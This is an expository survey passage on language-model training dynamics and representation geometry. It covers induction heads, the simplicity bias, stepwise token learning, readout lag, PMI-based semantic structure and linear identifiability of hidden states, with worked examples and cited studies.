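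Suppose the symbols are A, B and C, and that so far B has followed A six times and C has followed A once. If every set of probabilities was equally likely beforehand, the best estimate for each symbol after A is

(times the symbol has followed A + 1) / (times any symbol has followed A + 3)

This gives B a probability of 0.7, C 0.2 and A 0.1. A cruder method would ignore the order of the symbols and count only how often each has appeared in the sequence.

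A transformer with two attention layers first gave all the symbols equal probability. Its loss dropped quickly as it adopted the cruder method, then stayed almost level for a long time. Finally, the loss dropped again, almost to the best possible value, as the predictions changed rapidly to the correct bigram estimates. The loss of a transformer with one layer never dropped a second time.

The attention patterns showed how the two-layer model solved the task. It had formed an induction head, a mechanism that finds earlier occurrences of the current token and predicts what followed them. It works in two steps:

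1. In the first layer, each position attends to the one before it, so the position of a B that follows an A also stores the information that an A came before.
2. In the second layer, the current token attends to earlier positions that store the same token as their predecessor. If the current token is A, it finds that B, and the model raises the probability of B.

In ordinary text, an induction head lets a model repeat combinations it never saw in training. If a story has introduced a Professor Okafor, the next occurrence of "Professor" makes "Okafor" more likely. Edelman and colleagues call their version a statistical induction head because it combines all earlier occurrences into a probability.

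They also analysed a simplified version of the network mathematically. After one step of gradient descent, its second layer begins to match identical symbols, but its first layer still gives more weight to the current position than to the previous one. The first layer gives the previous position the most weight only after the second step. Each layer's gradient depends on how far the other layer has developed, which helps explain why a long period of little progress can end suddenly.

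Learning the simpler unigram method first slowed the model's learning of the bigram method. Transformers trained on chains in which every symbol was equally common, so that counting symbols was useless, learned the bigram method much faster, even when tested on the original kind of sequence. The unigram stage is therefore not a necessary step toward the bigram stage, at least in this task. In a further experiment, where each symbol depended on the previous two, the model started with equal probabilities and then learned unigrams, bigrams and trigrams in turn.

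This task involves frequencies within one sequence, whereas the learning phases of real language models involve frequencies across a whole corpus. The experiment therefore shows how one order of learning can arise, but it doesn't directly test the order in real text. Olsson and colleagues (2022) report that induction heads appear suddenly in large models, roughly 1–2% of the way through training. Michaelov and colleagues cite evidence that these heads form only after a model has learned to predict the n-grams of its training data.

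### The bias toward simple statistics

Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first, which researchers call a simplicity bias. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose et al., 2024) reports that, as measured by KL divergence, Pythia's outputs moved closer to the unigram and bigram distributions during training and later moved away from them. Michaelov and colleagues' correlations followed a similar pattern.

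In *Context Staircase*, Yao, Hang and Xu (2026) derive one possible cause of this bias that applies when a network's weights start out very small. They consider a simple network that adds the embeddings of all the tokens in the context and applies a curved function to the sum. They sort the terms in the gradient of a token's embedding by how many other tokens each involves.

The order-zero term depends only on which answers tend to occur when this token is somewhere in the context. The order-one term also depends on a second token, the order-two term on a third, and so on. Each additional token multiplies the term by another embedding. If the numbers in the embeddings are typically of size s, the order-m term is initially about s^m times the size of the order-zero term. With s = 0.01, the order-one term starts about 100 times smaller than the order-zero term, and the order-two term about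 10,000 times smaller. This difference disappears as training enlarges the embeddings.

Yao and colleagues illustrate the effect with two arithmetic tasks. In the first, a network was trained to add two numbers. Each number alone gives some information about the answer, since larger numbers tend to produce larger sums. The number embeddings soon lined up in order, and odd and even numbers separated later.

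In the second task, the network must add two numbers and 1, then give the remainder after dividing by a fixed N. Knowing only one of the numbers leaves every remainder equally likely, so the order-zero statistics don't help. At first the embeddings pointed in almost the same direction, and the network made no progress until the higher-order terms became influential. Small starting weights can therefore delay learning when a task has no simple part. The proof assumes a network without attention and starting weights smaller than 1/√d, where d is the embedding dimension. The paper also derives related equations for attention.

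At order zero in this theory, the token can be anywhere in the context, whereas a bigram uses only the token just before the next word. This may explain why semantic similarity appears so early. In Edelman and colleagues' models, attention was at first spread evenly over the context, so the network roughly averaged the tokens in it. Averaging loses the order of the words but preserves the topic, so a model could learn that "syrup" is more likely in a text that mentions pancakes well before it could use the exact sequence of words. Michaelov and colleagues' similarity measure also averages the context's vectors.

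The early statistics don't disappear from trained models. In *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025), Chang and Bergen identified circuits in Pythia that predict bigrams. These circuits persist throughout training, although they become less effective and less distinct. Similarly, Michaelov and colleagues' regressions show that even late in training, models gave common words more probability than their 5-gram statistics justified. They also cite evidence that large models sometimes continue a familiar phrase when the context calls for a different word, and that this tendency may increase with size.

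Nguyen (2024) found that rules built from n-grams in the training data could match a model's top prediction for up to 68–79% of tokens. But the procedure picked the best rule separately for each token, so the result shows how often a suitable n-gram rule exists, not that the model follows these rules.

### Individual tokens improve in steps

The three phases describe averages over thousands of words. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead tracked the loss on individual tokens, each in its own context. In their main experiment, they trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code.

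A model's overall loss falls smoothly, but the loss on a single token typically stays level for some time, drops within a fairly short period and then levels off again. Wang and colleagues describe this with an S-shaped curve:

loss(t) ≈ final loss + Δ × [1 − σ(λ(t − τ))]

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), Δ is the size of the drop, λ is its steepness and τ is the learning time, the moment halfway through the drop. In the examples they compared, the same token improved at nearly the same time in training runs with different random seeds. The learning time therefore seems to depend mostly on the text.

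Average learning times follow much the same order as the phases. The model learned common tokens before rare ones. It also learned tokens predictable from a few preceding words before those that needed a long context, and this trend continued beyond context lengths of 256 tokens. It learned books, papers and general web text first, then mathematics, and then reasoning and code. Each comparison covers only one property, so together they can't separate the effects of rarity, context length and subject.

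Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can't predict a token well until it has learned every pattern the token depends on, so the last pattern learned determines when the model can predict the token well. For example, a model can learn fairly early that a place name is likely to follow "The capital of Australia is", but it can't predict "Canberra" well until it has learned that Canberra is the capital.

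The overall loss is smooth because these drops happen at different times. Wang and colleagues found that the drops had similar shapes, so how fast the overall loss falls depends mainly on how many tokens are near their learning time. The number of tokens decreases with later learning times, roughly following a power law. By combining the distribution of learning times with one average drop shape, they closely reproduced the rate at which the overall loss fell. The same method worked when they compared models of different sizes and models trained on different amounts of text.

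The S-shaped curve is a convenient description that makes each token's drop look tidier than the noisy data, but two experiments support the broader account. In the first, small transformers learned to solve arithmetic expressions with lengths from 1 to 10. They solved short expressions first. When all lengths were equally common, the overall loss fell almost in a straight line instead of following a power law, which showed that changing the mix of difficulties changed the shape of the overall loss curve.

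In the second experiment, Wang and colleagues estimated when a small model would learn the tokens in various training samples. They then gave it more of the samples whose tokens it was due to learn between steps 2,000 and 3,800. Its loss on held-out text fell 11% faster than with the original mix.

### When the readout lags behind

All of these dates come from the models' outputs, and an output depends on the readout as well as the hidden state. He and colleagues split the change in a logit between two points in training into three parts:

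Δℓ_v = Δh · w_v + h · Δw_v + Δh · Δw_v

The first part comes from the hidden state, the second from the readout, and the third from both changing together. We can't tell from a rising probability which part is responsible.

He and colleagues found that Pythia's readout changes most early in training, between about steps 512 and 1,600 (0.4–1.1% of the way through). OLMo 2 showed a peak in this change at a similar stage, but it wasn't statistically distinguishable from chance.

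To find out whether the readout lags behind the hidden states, He and colleagues combined hidden states from one point in training with the readout from another. When they used Pythia-1B's hidden states from step 256, the readout from step 1,000 gave an average loss 1.50 nats lower than the readout from step 256. For hidden states from step 512, the improvement was only 0.15 nats. The hidden states therefore already contained some of the information needed for better predictions before the model's own readout could use it.

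Subject–verb agreement shows a more complicated delay. In the test described earlier, a probe could read the subject's number from Pythia-6.9B's hidden states before the model's own readout could use it. Readouts from other intermediate points in training did no better with the hidden states from step 512, so the delay wasn't due only to the readout. The hidden states also had to change before any of these readouts could use the information.

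Using the final readout at step 1,000 raised Pythia-1B's accuracy at choosing verbs from 80% to 92.5%. But when the researchers rotated the final readout to match the step-1,000 readout as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 56.6%. This makes the improvement weaker evidence of a lag than the results for next-token prediction.

The measurement problem affects some phases more than others. Learning word frequencies requires little from the hidden states, so the outputs are a reasonable guide to when the model learns them. Grammatical number has to be in the hidden state before the readout can use it, so it may appear in the outputs well after the model has started to represent it.

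He and colleagues tested whether the readout's learning speed affects this timing. They trained models with 31 million weights that differed only in the readout's learning rate, then compared how well a probe and the model itself could predict whether the next token would be common or rare. The early gap between the probe and the model was larger when the readout learned more slowly. The gap closed by step 2,048 at a quarter of the normal learning rate, and by step 1,024 at both the normal rate and four times that rate.

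Early in training, after 270 million tokens, the model with the fastest readout had a loss 1.20 nats lower than the model with the normal one. By the end, all the models' losses were within 0.06 nats of each other. The researchers trained only one model per setting. The readout also makes up a much larger share of the weights in such small models than in large ones, so the effect may be weaker in large models.

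## How does predicting words arrange meanings in a space?

Language models usually give related words and contexts similar vectors. For example, the hidden state after "The robin" tends to be closer to the state after "The salmon" than to the state after "The oak". The training loss contains nothing about animals or plants, but robins and salmon do some of the same things, so some of the same words follow their names.

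If two contexts have similar next-token distributions, the model needs similar logits for both. It computes all its logits with the same readout, so the simplest way to do this is to compute similar hidden states. Gradient descent tends to make the states similar because it pulls each one toward the readout row of the token that comes next. "Moves" can follow both "robin" and "salmon", so both states are pulled toward its row, while "flies" mostly pulls the state for "robin" toward its own. In the same way, tokens that follow the same contexts come to have similar readout rows.

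### The company words keep

In the 1950s, the linguists Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth argued that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts, an idea now called the distributional hypothesis. A word's contexts can therefore give clues to its meaning. Someone who reads "a glass of zorva" and "the zorva had gone sour" can guess that zorva is a drink. But words that occur in similar contexts don't always have similar meanings. "Hot" and "cold" occur in much the same contexts, so a method that uses only contexts tends to give them similar vectors.

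In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues turned the hypothesis into a fast training method called word2vec. It gives every word two fixed vectors, one for the word itself and one for when it serves as context. The best-known version trains on real pairs of nearby words and on fake pairs, in which it picks one word at random, favoring frequent words. It adjusts the vectors so that the dot product of a word's vector and a context word's vector is high if the pair is likely to be real.

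Suppose there are k fake pairs for every real one. The pair (w, c) then appears as a real pair in proportion to P(w, c), and as a fake one in proportion to k·P(w)·P(c). Word2vec's loss is a two-outcome version of cross-entropy, so the best dot product is the logarithm of the odds that the pair is real:

w · c = log [P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c))] − log k

The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words. It is zero if they occur together exactly as often as they would by chance, and negative if they occur together less often. If they occur together 50 times as often as they would by chance, their PMI is ln 50, or about 3.9.

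Levy and Goldberg (2014) derived this result in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*. It means that word2vec approximates a huge table of PMI values, shifted by a constant, as the product of two much smaller matrices, without ever building the table. They also factorised such a table directly, and the resulting vectors did at least as well as word2vec's on word similarity tests but worse on analogies. Levy and Goldberg suspected that word2vec did better on analogies because it gives some pairs more weight than others.

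A language model's readout does something similar, with whole contexts in place of single words. If the model predicts perfectly, its logit for token v in context c is log p(v | c) plus a constant that is the same for every token. The log-probability has two parts:

log p(v | c) = PMI(v, c) + log p(v)

The second part is the token's overall frequency, which models learn first. The rest of what the model has to learn is the PMI between the context and each token.

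### A worked example

An imaginary language has four equally common contexts, two of them animals and two of them plants. "Moves" follows each animal half the time, and "roots" follows each plant half the time. The rest of the time, each context is followed by a word that follows no other context.

| Context | moves | roots | flies | swims | bark | petals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| robin | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
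| salmon | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| oak | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| rose | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

First subtract the mean of each column, which is the overall frequency of that next word. The row for "robin" becomes 0.25, −0.25, 0.375, −0.125, −0.125 and −0.125. Then apply singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern assigns one number to every row and one to every column. Its contribution to a cell is the row's number times the column's number times the pattern's strength, called its singular value. Here there are three patterns:

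| Pattern | Singular value | Numbers for the contexts | Numbers for the next words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal or plant | 0.87 | robin and salmon 0.5, oak and rose −0.5 | moves 0.58, flies and swims 0.29, roots −0.58, bark and petals −0.29 |
| Robin or salmon | 0.50 | robin 0.71, salmon −0.71 | flies 0.71, swims −0.71 |
| Oak or rose | 0.50 | oak 0.71, rose −0.71 | bark 0.71, petals −0.71 |

The animal–plant pattern has the largest singular value because it involves all four contexts and all six next words. If we add only this pattern back to the column means, we get a prediction for "robin" of 50% "moves", 25% "flies" and 25% "swims". This is the best guess of someone who knows only that a robin is an animal. Adding the robin–salmon pattern shifts the 25% from "swims" to "flies".

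We can use the patterns as the axes of a space. A context's coordinate on each axis is its number in that pattern times that pattern's singular value. In this space, "robin" is 0.71 from "salmon" and 1 from each plant. The original table had no column for "animal", but the distinction between animals and plants has become the main axis.

### Why broad distinctions come first

Although a network could in principle learn all three patterns at the same speed, one with several layers learns the strongest first. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) explain why in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* by studying deep linear networks, which multiply their input by one matrix after another with no other operation in between. These networks can compute only what a single matrix can, but they learn differently.

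Consider one pattern with singular value s. In a network with two layers of weights, the strength a that the network has learned so far is the product of a weight u in one layer and a weight v in the other. Under squared error, the loss for this pattern is ½(s − uv)². Gradient descent changes u at a rate of v(s − a) and v at a rate of u(s − a). If u and v start out equal, then

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

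The pattern's learned strength, a, grows slowly at first because each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, and both are small. Growth then speeds up, and levels off as a approaches s. Early on, a grows exponentially at a rate of 2s, so growth speeds up sooner for stronger patterns.

Suppose every pattern in our example starts with a strength of 0.001. The animal–plant pattern reaches half its final strength at time 3.9, when the two finer patterns are at 9% of theirs. The finer patterns reach half at time 6.2. In a network with a single layer of weights, the equation is da/dt = s − a, without the factor a that makes early growth slow. Patterns that start from zero then all reach half their final strength at the same time. The deeper network therefore learns strong patterns earlier because it has more than one layer of weights and those weights start small.

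### What changes under cross-entropy

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, extend this account to language models. Each entry in their matrix is 1 if the token ever follows the context in the training text and 0 otherwise. They then subtract each context's average over the vocabulary, instead of each token's average over the contexts. In our example, the animal–plant pattern now has a singular value of 1.73, and the finer splits have 1 each. A weaker pattern, with a singular value of 0.58, separates the common words "moves" and "roots" from the four rarer ones.

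It seems odd to ignore how often each token occurs, since frequencies are exactly what the loss rewards. The reason is that softmax can't produce a probability of zero. "Roots" never follows "robin", so the best logit for it is minus infinity, and the gap between possible and impossible tokens keeps growing for as long as training continues. Among possible tokens, the gaps settle at finite values. Zhao and colleagues showed in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* that for two such tokens y and z,

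(w_y − w_z) · h = log [p(y) / p(z)]

where w_y and w_z are their readout rows and h is the hidden state.

For example, suppose that "moves" follows "robin" 90% of the time and "flies" 10%, while after "sparrow" the percentages are reversed. During training, the logit for "moves" minus the logit for "flies" settles at 2.2 after "robin" and −2.2 after "sparrow". But both hidden states also have a growing component that separates these two words from all the others. Because this component is the same for both birds, the angle between their states shrinks toward zero, even though the model predicts the right frequencies for each.

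The result depends on strong assumptions. The theory treats each context's hidden state as a set of free numbers that training can adjust directly, ignoring the network that computes them. It also requires training that continues almost indefinitely, and hidden states with at least as many numbers as the vocabulary has tokens. The smallest GPT-2 falls far short of that size, with 768 numbers in a hidden state and about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary. The theory's limit is also sensitive to rare events, since a single typing error in the corpus can turn a 0 into a 1.

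The proof that models learn strong patterns first applies only to squared error. Under cross-entropy, the growth of one pattern affects the others, which makes the equations much harder to solve. Squared error is a reasonable approximation early in training, when all the logits are near zero. Zhao and Thrampoulidis used cross-entropy to train a two-layer transformer on sentences of the form "The organism that lives in water is the trout". The model separated animals from plants within 20 passes through the data, but learned finer distinctions, such as which organisms live in water, between the 40th and 200th passes.

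Zhao and Thrampoulidis also applied the method to children's stories and Wikipedia text, using a vocabulary of 1,000 words and 10,000 short contexts. Individual patterns usually had no clear meaning. But when they grouped words by whether their values were positive or negative in each of the five to seven strongest patterns, some groups consisted of past-tense verbs, names, months or numbers. Contexts ending in phrases such as "want to" had the same combination of signs as the infinitives that follow them.

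For GPT-2, the matrix was too large to factorise, so Zhao and colleagues took the patterns from the model's readout. They found meaningful groups there, which is evidence that GPT-2 arranges words by meaning, but doesn't show that this arrangement comes from the matrix. They tested the link more directly with a small transformer, which they trained until its loss nearly reached the minimum. They calculated the angles between its hidden states from the training text alone, and these closely resembled the angles in the trained model.

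### How accurate the predictions have to be

Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, derives a guarantee that doesn't require endless training. It compares the distance D between two tokens' readout rows with the difference between the contexts in which the tokens occur. Wang measures this difference by the Hellinger distance H, which is 0 if the tokens occur in the same contexts equally often and 1 if they have no contexts in common. The guarantee is

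√(1 − exp(−b²D²/8)) − √(ε/p) ≤ H ≤ √(1 − exp(−B²D²/8)) + √(ε/p)

where ε is the model's average KL divergence from the true distribution and p is the frequency of the rarer token. The constants b and B describe how much the hidden states vary in the directions that separate tokens. If ε is zero, two tokens have the same readout row exactly when they occur in the same contexts.

The guarantee is much weaker for imperfect models. Suppose the rarer token makes up one in every thousand tokens. To keep the error term √(ε/p) at or below 0.1, the model's KL divergence would have to be at most 0.00001 nats. With a divergence of 0.1 nats, the error term is 10, and the bound is useless because H can't exceed 1. This is the worst case, where the model's errors fall on the very tokens we are comparing, so real models may do far better. In Wang's simulation, a model trained on next-token prediction wasn't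 given the 16 groups its tokens belonged to, yet the distances between the groups' vectors had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the differences between their contexts.

The constants b and B also depend on the coordinates we use for the vectors. The loss doesn't fully determine those coordinates, a problem we discuss in the next section.

### Circles, timelines and trees

The months of the year follow one another in a cycle, and researchers have found that language models arrange them in a circle. The models arrange historical years along a curve. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace these shapes to how often words occur together. For two months, that frequency, compared with chance, depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year.

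The four seasons illustrate why this produces a circle. Suppose the association between a season and itself is 1, between neighbouring seasons 0.5, and between opposite seasons 0.2. After we subtract the averages, two patterns are equally strong. One assigns 1 to spring, −1 to autumn and 0 to the others. The other assigns 1 to summer, −1 to winter and 0 to the others. If we use these two patterns as the axes of a graph, the seasons lie on a circle in calendar order. A third pattern, a quarter as strong, separates spring and autumn from summer and winter.

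Karkada and colleagues prove that for any cycle with this symmetry, the patterns are sine and cosine waves. The slowest waves go through one full cycle per year and place the months on a circle, while faster waves bend the circle in further dimensions. If the association between months decays exponentially with the time between them, the size of the wave with n cycles per year is proportional to

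1 / √(1 + σ²π²n²)

where σ describes how far the association reaches, as a fraction of half a year. With σ = 0.5, the wave with two cycles per year is 56% as large as the wave with one.

Historical years don't wrap around, so their vectors form an open curve. Faster waves add ripples to this curve, and each additional wave helps a linear probe estimate the year from the vector more precisely.

The shapes calculated from these formulas closely matched both word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the internal states of large language models. To see how much the circle depended on months appearing together, Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months. The months still formed a circle in vectors of moderate length, because the use of many other words also varies with the time of year. "Snow", for instance, appears more often near "January" and "February" than near "July",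 which is enough to bring "January" and "February" together even if no sentence mentions both.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) applies the same approach to hierarchies. It uses WordNet, a database that records, for example, that a bird is a kind of animal and an animal is a kind of organism. Words fewer steps apart in WordNet occur together more often. The association score for words d steps apart averages about 1.97·e^(−1.24d). This gives 0.17 for "bird" and "fish", which are two steps apart via "animal", and 0.014 for "bird" and "tree", which are four steps apart.

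Nava and Wyart prove that in a balanced tree where every category has two subcategories, such a decline makes broad splits stronger than fine ones. The strongest pattern has the same sign for every word. The next separates the two main branches, such as animals and plants, and weaker ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Real text only approximately follows the formula, so they tested the result on many 15-word trees from WordNet. The main axes matched the theory far better than after the words were randomly shuffled.

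Nava and Wyart calculated the word2vec vectors directly from the co-occurrence matrix instead of training them, so their word2vec test mainly shows that the text contains the tree pattern. Their test on Gemma 2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights, is more informative because Gemma learned by predicting tokens in context, and its readout rows still showed the same coarse and fine splits.

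These results also weaken an earlier argument by Park and colleagues. They found that in Gemma, the step from "animal" to "bird" is roughly perpendicular to the vector for "animal", and proposed that this is useful because it lets the model change the kind of animal without changing whether something is an animal. Nava and Wyart get almost the same angles from word co-occurrence alone. The model might still use the angles, but their existence isn't good evidence of a special mechanism for hierarchies.

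### Why some concepts become directions

In many models, the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" is roughly parallel to the difference between "man" and "woman". Such examples led to the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent many concepts as directions. If it is right, a probe that learns a direction from one set of words should also work on other words.

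PMI suggests one reason for the parallel differences. For any context word c,

PMI(king, c) − PMI(queen, c) = log [P(c | king) / P(c | queen)]

Suppose "she" is ten times as likely near "queen" as near "king", and also ten times as likely near "woman" as near "man". If the two ratios match for every context word, the PMI row for "queen" minus the row for "king" equals the row for "woman" minus the row for "man", so the four rows form a parallelogram. Karkada and colleagues cite work by Korchinski and colleagues showing that such parallelograms arise when attributes such as gender affect co-occurrence almost independently of each other.

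Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, study how such directions change during training. In their simplest case, a linear network learns about squares and circles that are either red or blue. We can write the average representation of each of the four classes as

mean ± S ± C ± I

where S is a vector for shape, C a vector for colour, and I an interaction vector that is positive for red squares and blue circles and negative for the other two classes. Squares and circles then differ by 2(S + I) if they are red and by 2(S − I) if they are blue. If S and I are perpendicular, the cosine of the angle between these differences is

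α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν), where ν = |I|² / |S|²

When α = 1, the two differences are parallel, and a probe for shape trained only on red examples should work on blue ones. For a network with two layers of weights, Yang and colleagues prove that ν ends at √(ν_x·ν_y), where ν_x is the ratio in the inputs and ν_y is the ratio in the targets. If ν_x = 0.5 and ν_y = 0.02, for example, α ends at 0.82. If the targets contain no interaction, the directions become parallel, however complicated the inputs are.

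α can rise above this final value before settling there. If shape is the stronger pattern and the starting weights are small, shape grows first, as the animal–plant distinction did in the worked example. While the interaction is still tiny, the two directions are almost parallel, and they stay that way longer when the starting weights are smaller. α then falls as the interaction grows. Experiments with small image-recognition networks gave similar results, and α peaked lower when the starting weights were larger.

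Yang and colleagues point out that each target in next-token prediction is a sample from a distribution, so ν_y may not be small. We therefore shouldn't expect perfectly parallel directions in language models. The nonlinear functions inside a network can also make directions less parallel. Yang and colleagues proved this for two families of functions in very wide networks with two layers of weights, and tested a related idea on the language model Gemma 4 E2B. They used 18 bilingual concepts, such as the difference between English and Spanish, with 80 word pairs each. Removing the nonlinear function from one late part of the network made the directions more parallel for all 18 concepts. Probe accuracy on new words improved or stayed the same for 17 of them, and the average gain was about one percentage point.

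The Gemma experiment supports the claim about nonlinear functions, even though Gemma uses a different function from those in the proof. It doesn't test the theory of training, because the researchers examined only the finished model.

### When every context is unique

Most of these explanations rely on different contexts sharing next tokens, but most long contexts occur only once, with a single continuation. Training to the limit should then group contexts by their next token and place the groups equally far apart, a pattern researchers call neural collapse.

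The models that Zhao and colleagues trained for *Structure Before Collapse* grouped such contexts by colour and shape before moving toward this arrangement, probably because even a unique context can contain words that appear in other contexts. In their colour-and-shape language, "dark red" and "light red" never appear in the same example, but both appear with the labels "red circle", "red square", "red triangle" and "red star". These shared labels pull the two embeddings in the same directions, which makes the hidden states similar too. Zhao and colleagues prove that, for a simplified model that adds up word vectors, even the first step of gradient descent favours grouping by shared attributes under certain starting conditions.

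They also tried two artificial languages more like real ones. In one, the class of the object depended on the classes of both the subject and the verb, much as "tuna" is more likely than "cookie" to follow "The cat devoured the". In the other, brackets marked the structure of each sentence, and this structure determined which earlier word controlled the class of the last word. In both languages, the models again grouped contexts by meaning first and partly lost the grouping later.

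How long the grouping lasts depends on the model. In the bracketed language, transformers with hidden states of 8 or 16 numbers kept more of it than wider ones, and traces remained after 10,000 passes through the data. The grouping could also survive in early and middle layers after it had weakened near the readout. In the simplified model, it disappeared only if the researchers rescaled every hidden state to the same length. Large language models see most of their text only once, so they may stop training long before their hidden states collapse, but these experiments don't test that case.

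### What word statistics leave out

Pairwise co-occurrence can't capture everything a hidden state needs to contain. "The robin watched the salmon until it" and "The salmon watched the robin until it" have the same words, but the likely next word is "flew" in one and "swam" in the other, depending on which animal "it" refers to. Adding up word vectors gives both contexts the same state, so a model has to use word order to tell them apart.

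Ambiguous words cause a similar problem. Word2vec gives "bank" one vector for both its river and money senses, while a transformer can compute a different hidden state for each use. Nava and Wyart excluded from their tests any word with more than one sense in their word list, and they examined Gemma's readout, which has only one row per token regardless of context.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis do consider whole contexts, but they treat each hidden state as a free parameter to be optimized in training. Their theory can describe where the states for contexts in the training text should end up, but not how attention and the other parts of a transformer compute those states, or where the state for a new context will lie. They call the role of the architecture an open problem.

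Karkada and colleagues suggest why word-level theories still match large models so well. They cite evidence that language models learn simple correlations between tokens before more complex ones, in line with the learning phases in the previous section. Models may therefore build their context-dependent calculations on an arrangement that already reflects word co-occurrence. This would explain why the months form a circle in both word2vec and large language models, but no theory yet describes how a deep network gets from that circle to the right hidden state for "five months after November".

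## How far do the output probabilities fix the internal representation?

Two language models can compute identical probabilities for every text and still differ internally. For example, if we copy a model and swap two neurons in one layer, along with all their connections, the list of weights changes but the outputs don't. We can also change the final hidden states by multiplying each one by an invertible matrix. If we multiply every readout row by the inverse of that matrix's transpose, the dot products between hidden states and readout rows stay the same, and so do the logits.

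The outputs therefore can't fully determine the final hidden states. But under fairly mild conditions, if two models have the same next-token distributions, their final hidden states can differ only by a matrix multiplication.

### Recovering a hidden state from the probabilities

A simple model might have three tokens and hidden states of two numbers, h₁ and h₂. If its readout rows are (1, 0) for "tea", (0, 1) for "coffee" and (0, 0) for "cocoa", their logits are h₁, h₂ and 0. If the probabilities in some context are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, then h₁ must be ln(0.7/0.1) = 1.95 and h₂ must be ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.69. Anyone who knows the readout can therefore work out the hidden state from the output probabilities.

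A second model could give the same probabilities in every context but have the readout rows (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 0). By the same reasoning, its hidden state must be (h₁, h₂ − h₁), which is (1.95, −1.25) in this context. The same matrix converts the first model's states into the second's in every context.

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove this for a large family of models that includes GPT-2 and GPT-3. For any two tokens a and b in a context c, the softmax total cancels out of the ratio of their probabilities:

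log [p(a | c) / p(b | c)] = (w_a − w_b) · h(c)

A second model with the same probabilities has the same ratio, so

(w_a − w_b) · h(c) = (w′_a − w′_b) · h′(c)

where the primes mark the second model. Let d be the length of the hidden states, and choose d pairs of tokens whose readout differences are linearly independent in both models, meaning that none is a combination of the others. Stack the differences as the rows of two square matrices, L and L′. Then L h(c) = L′ h′(c), and so

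h(c) = L⁻¹L′ h′(c)

The matrix L⁻¹L′ doesn't depend on the context, which completes the proof. The requirement that enough independent differences exist is called the diversity condition. Meeting it requires at least d + 1 tokens, and a language model's vocabulary usually contains far more.

A linear map preserves whatever a linear probe can read, because a weighted sum of the numbers in h is also a weighted sum of the numbers in h′. It doesn't preserve angles or distances. For example, the readout rows for "tea" and "coffee" are 90° apart in our first model and 45° apart in the second. Even the nearest neighbours can change. If three contexts have the states (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2.5) in the first model, the closest state to (0, 0) is (2, 0). In the second model, the same contexts have the states (0, 0), (2, −2) and (0, 2.5), so the closest state to (0, 0) is (0, 2.5).

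### Unused dimensions and earlier layers

Part of the hidden state may also have no effect on the output. If every readout row has a zero in third place, for example, another model could store anything in the third place of its hidden state and still produce the same output. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to such models, and to pairs whose hidden states have different lengths. Once we discard everything that can't affect the dot products, an invertible linear map again connects the two models. The number of dimensions left, called the effective complexity, must be the same in both.

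The paper's title refers to a consequence for probes. Among models with the same next-token distributions, either all have a given linear property or none do, as long as the property lies in the part of the hidden state that the readout uses. For example, suppose that a linear function of one model's hidden state at the end of a text gives the log-odds of "yes" over "no" that the model would compute if we added the question "Is the text written in English?" Any other model with the same distributions computes the same log-odds, and its hidden states are linearly related to the first model's, so it has such a function too. The argument doesn't explain why language models have linear properties in the first place.

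Separately trained models never have exactly equal outputs, though, and Marconato and colleagues argue that even ideal training might not make them equal. Softmax gives every possible text a nonzero probability, but some sequences never occur in real text, so no model that uses softmax can match the true distribution exactly.

Roeder and colleagues nevertheless found some evidence of the effect in the four public sizes of GPT-2. They ran the models on about 2,000 sentences and looked for linear relationships between the hidden states of each pair of models. The final layers were much more closely related than three earlier layers, as we would expect from the theorem.

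The theorem doesn't cover the earlier layers, because nonlinear calculations separate them from the logits. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) shows that if the later layers neither stretch nor shrink small distances too much, the outputs approximately fix an earlier layer's states, up to a rotation, reflection or shift. This condition fails wherever later layers discard information, because two different states then lead to the same output. Probes often find information that a model doesn't seem to use, so I doubt that the condition holds throughout a real language model.

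### When the outputs are only nearly equal

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models can have nearly equal outputs, as measured by KL divergence, and still have hidden states that are far from equivalent.

Their counterexample is easiest to picture with the readout rows arranged around a circle, like the hours on a clock, and each context's hidden state pointing closest to one token's row. The second model has the same arrangement but with the tokens shuffled. Making all the readout rows longer pushes the probability of the nearest token toward 1 in both models, so the KL divergence between their output distributions shrinks toward zero while the hidden states stay fixed. The table shows some of their simulation results. The last column is the average correlation between the two sets of hidden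 states after the best linear matching, where 1 would mean that a linear map connects them perfectly.

| Length of readout rows | KL divergence | Correlation of hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The counterexample works because KL divergence gives little weight to improbable tokens, while the proof of linear identifiability relies on them as much as on any others. Suppose one model gives "tea" a probability of 0.9998, "coffee" 0.00019 and "cocoa" 0.00001, and another swaps the last two probabilities. The KL divergence is only about 0.0005 nats, but the log-odds between "coffee" and "cocoa" change from 2.9 to −2.9, and the hidden state has to reflect that change.

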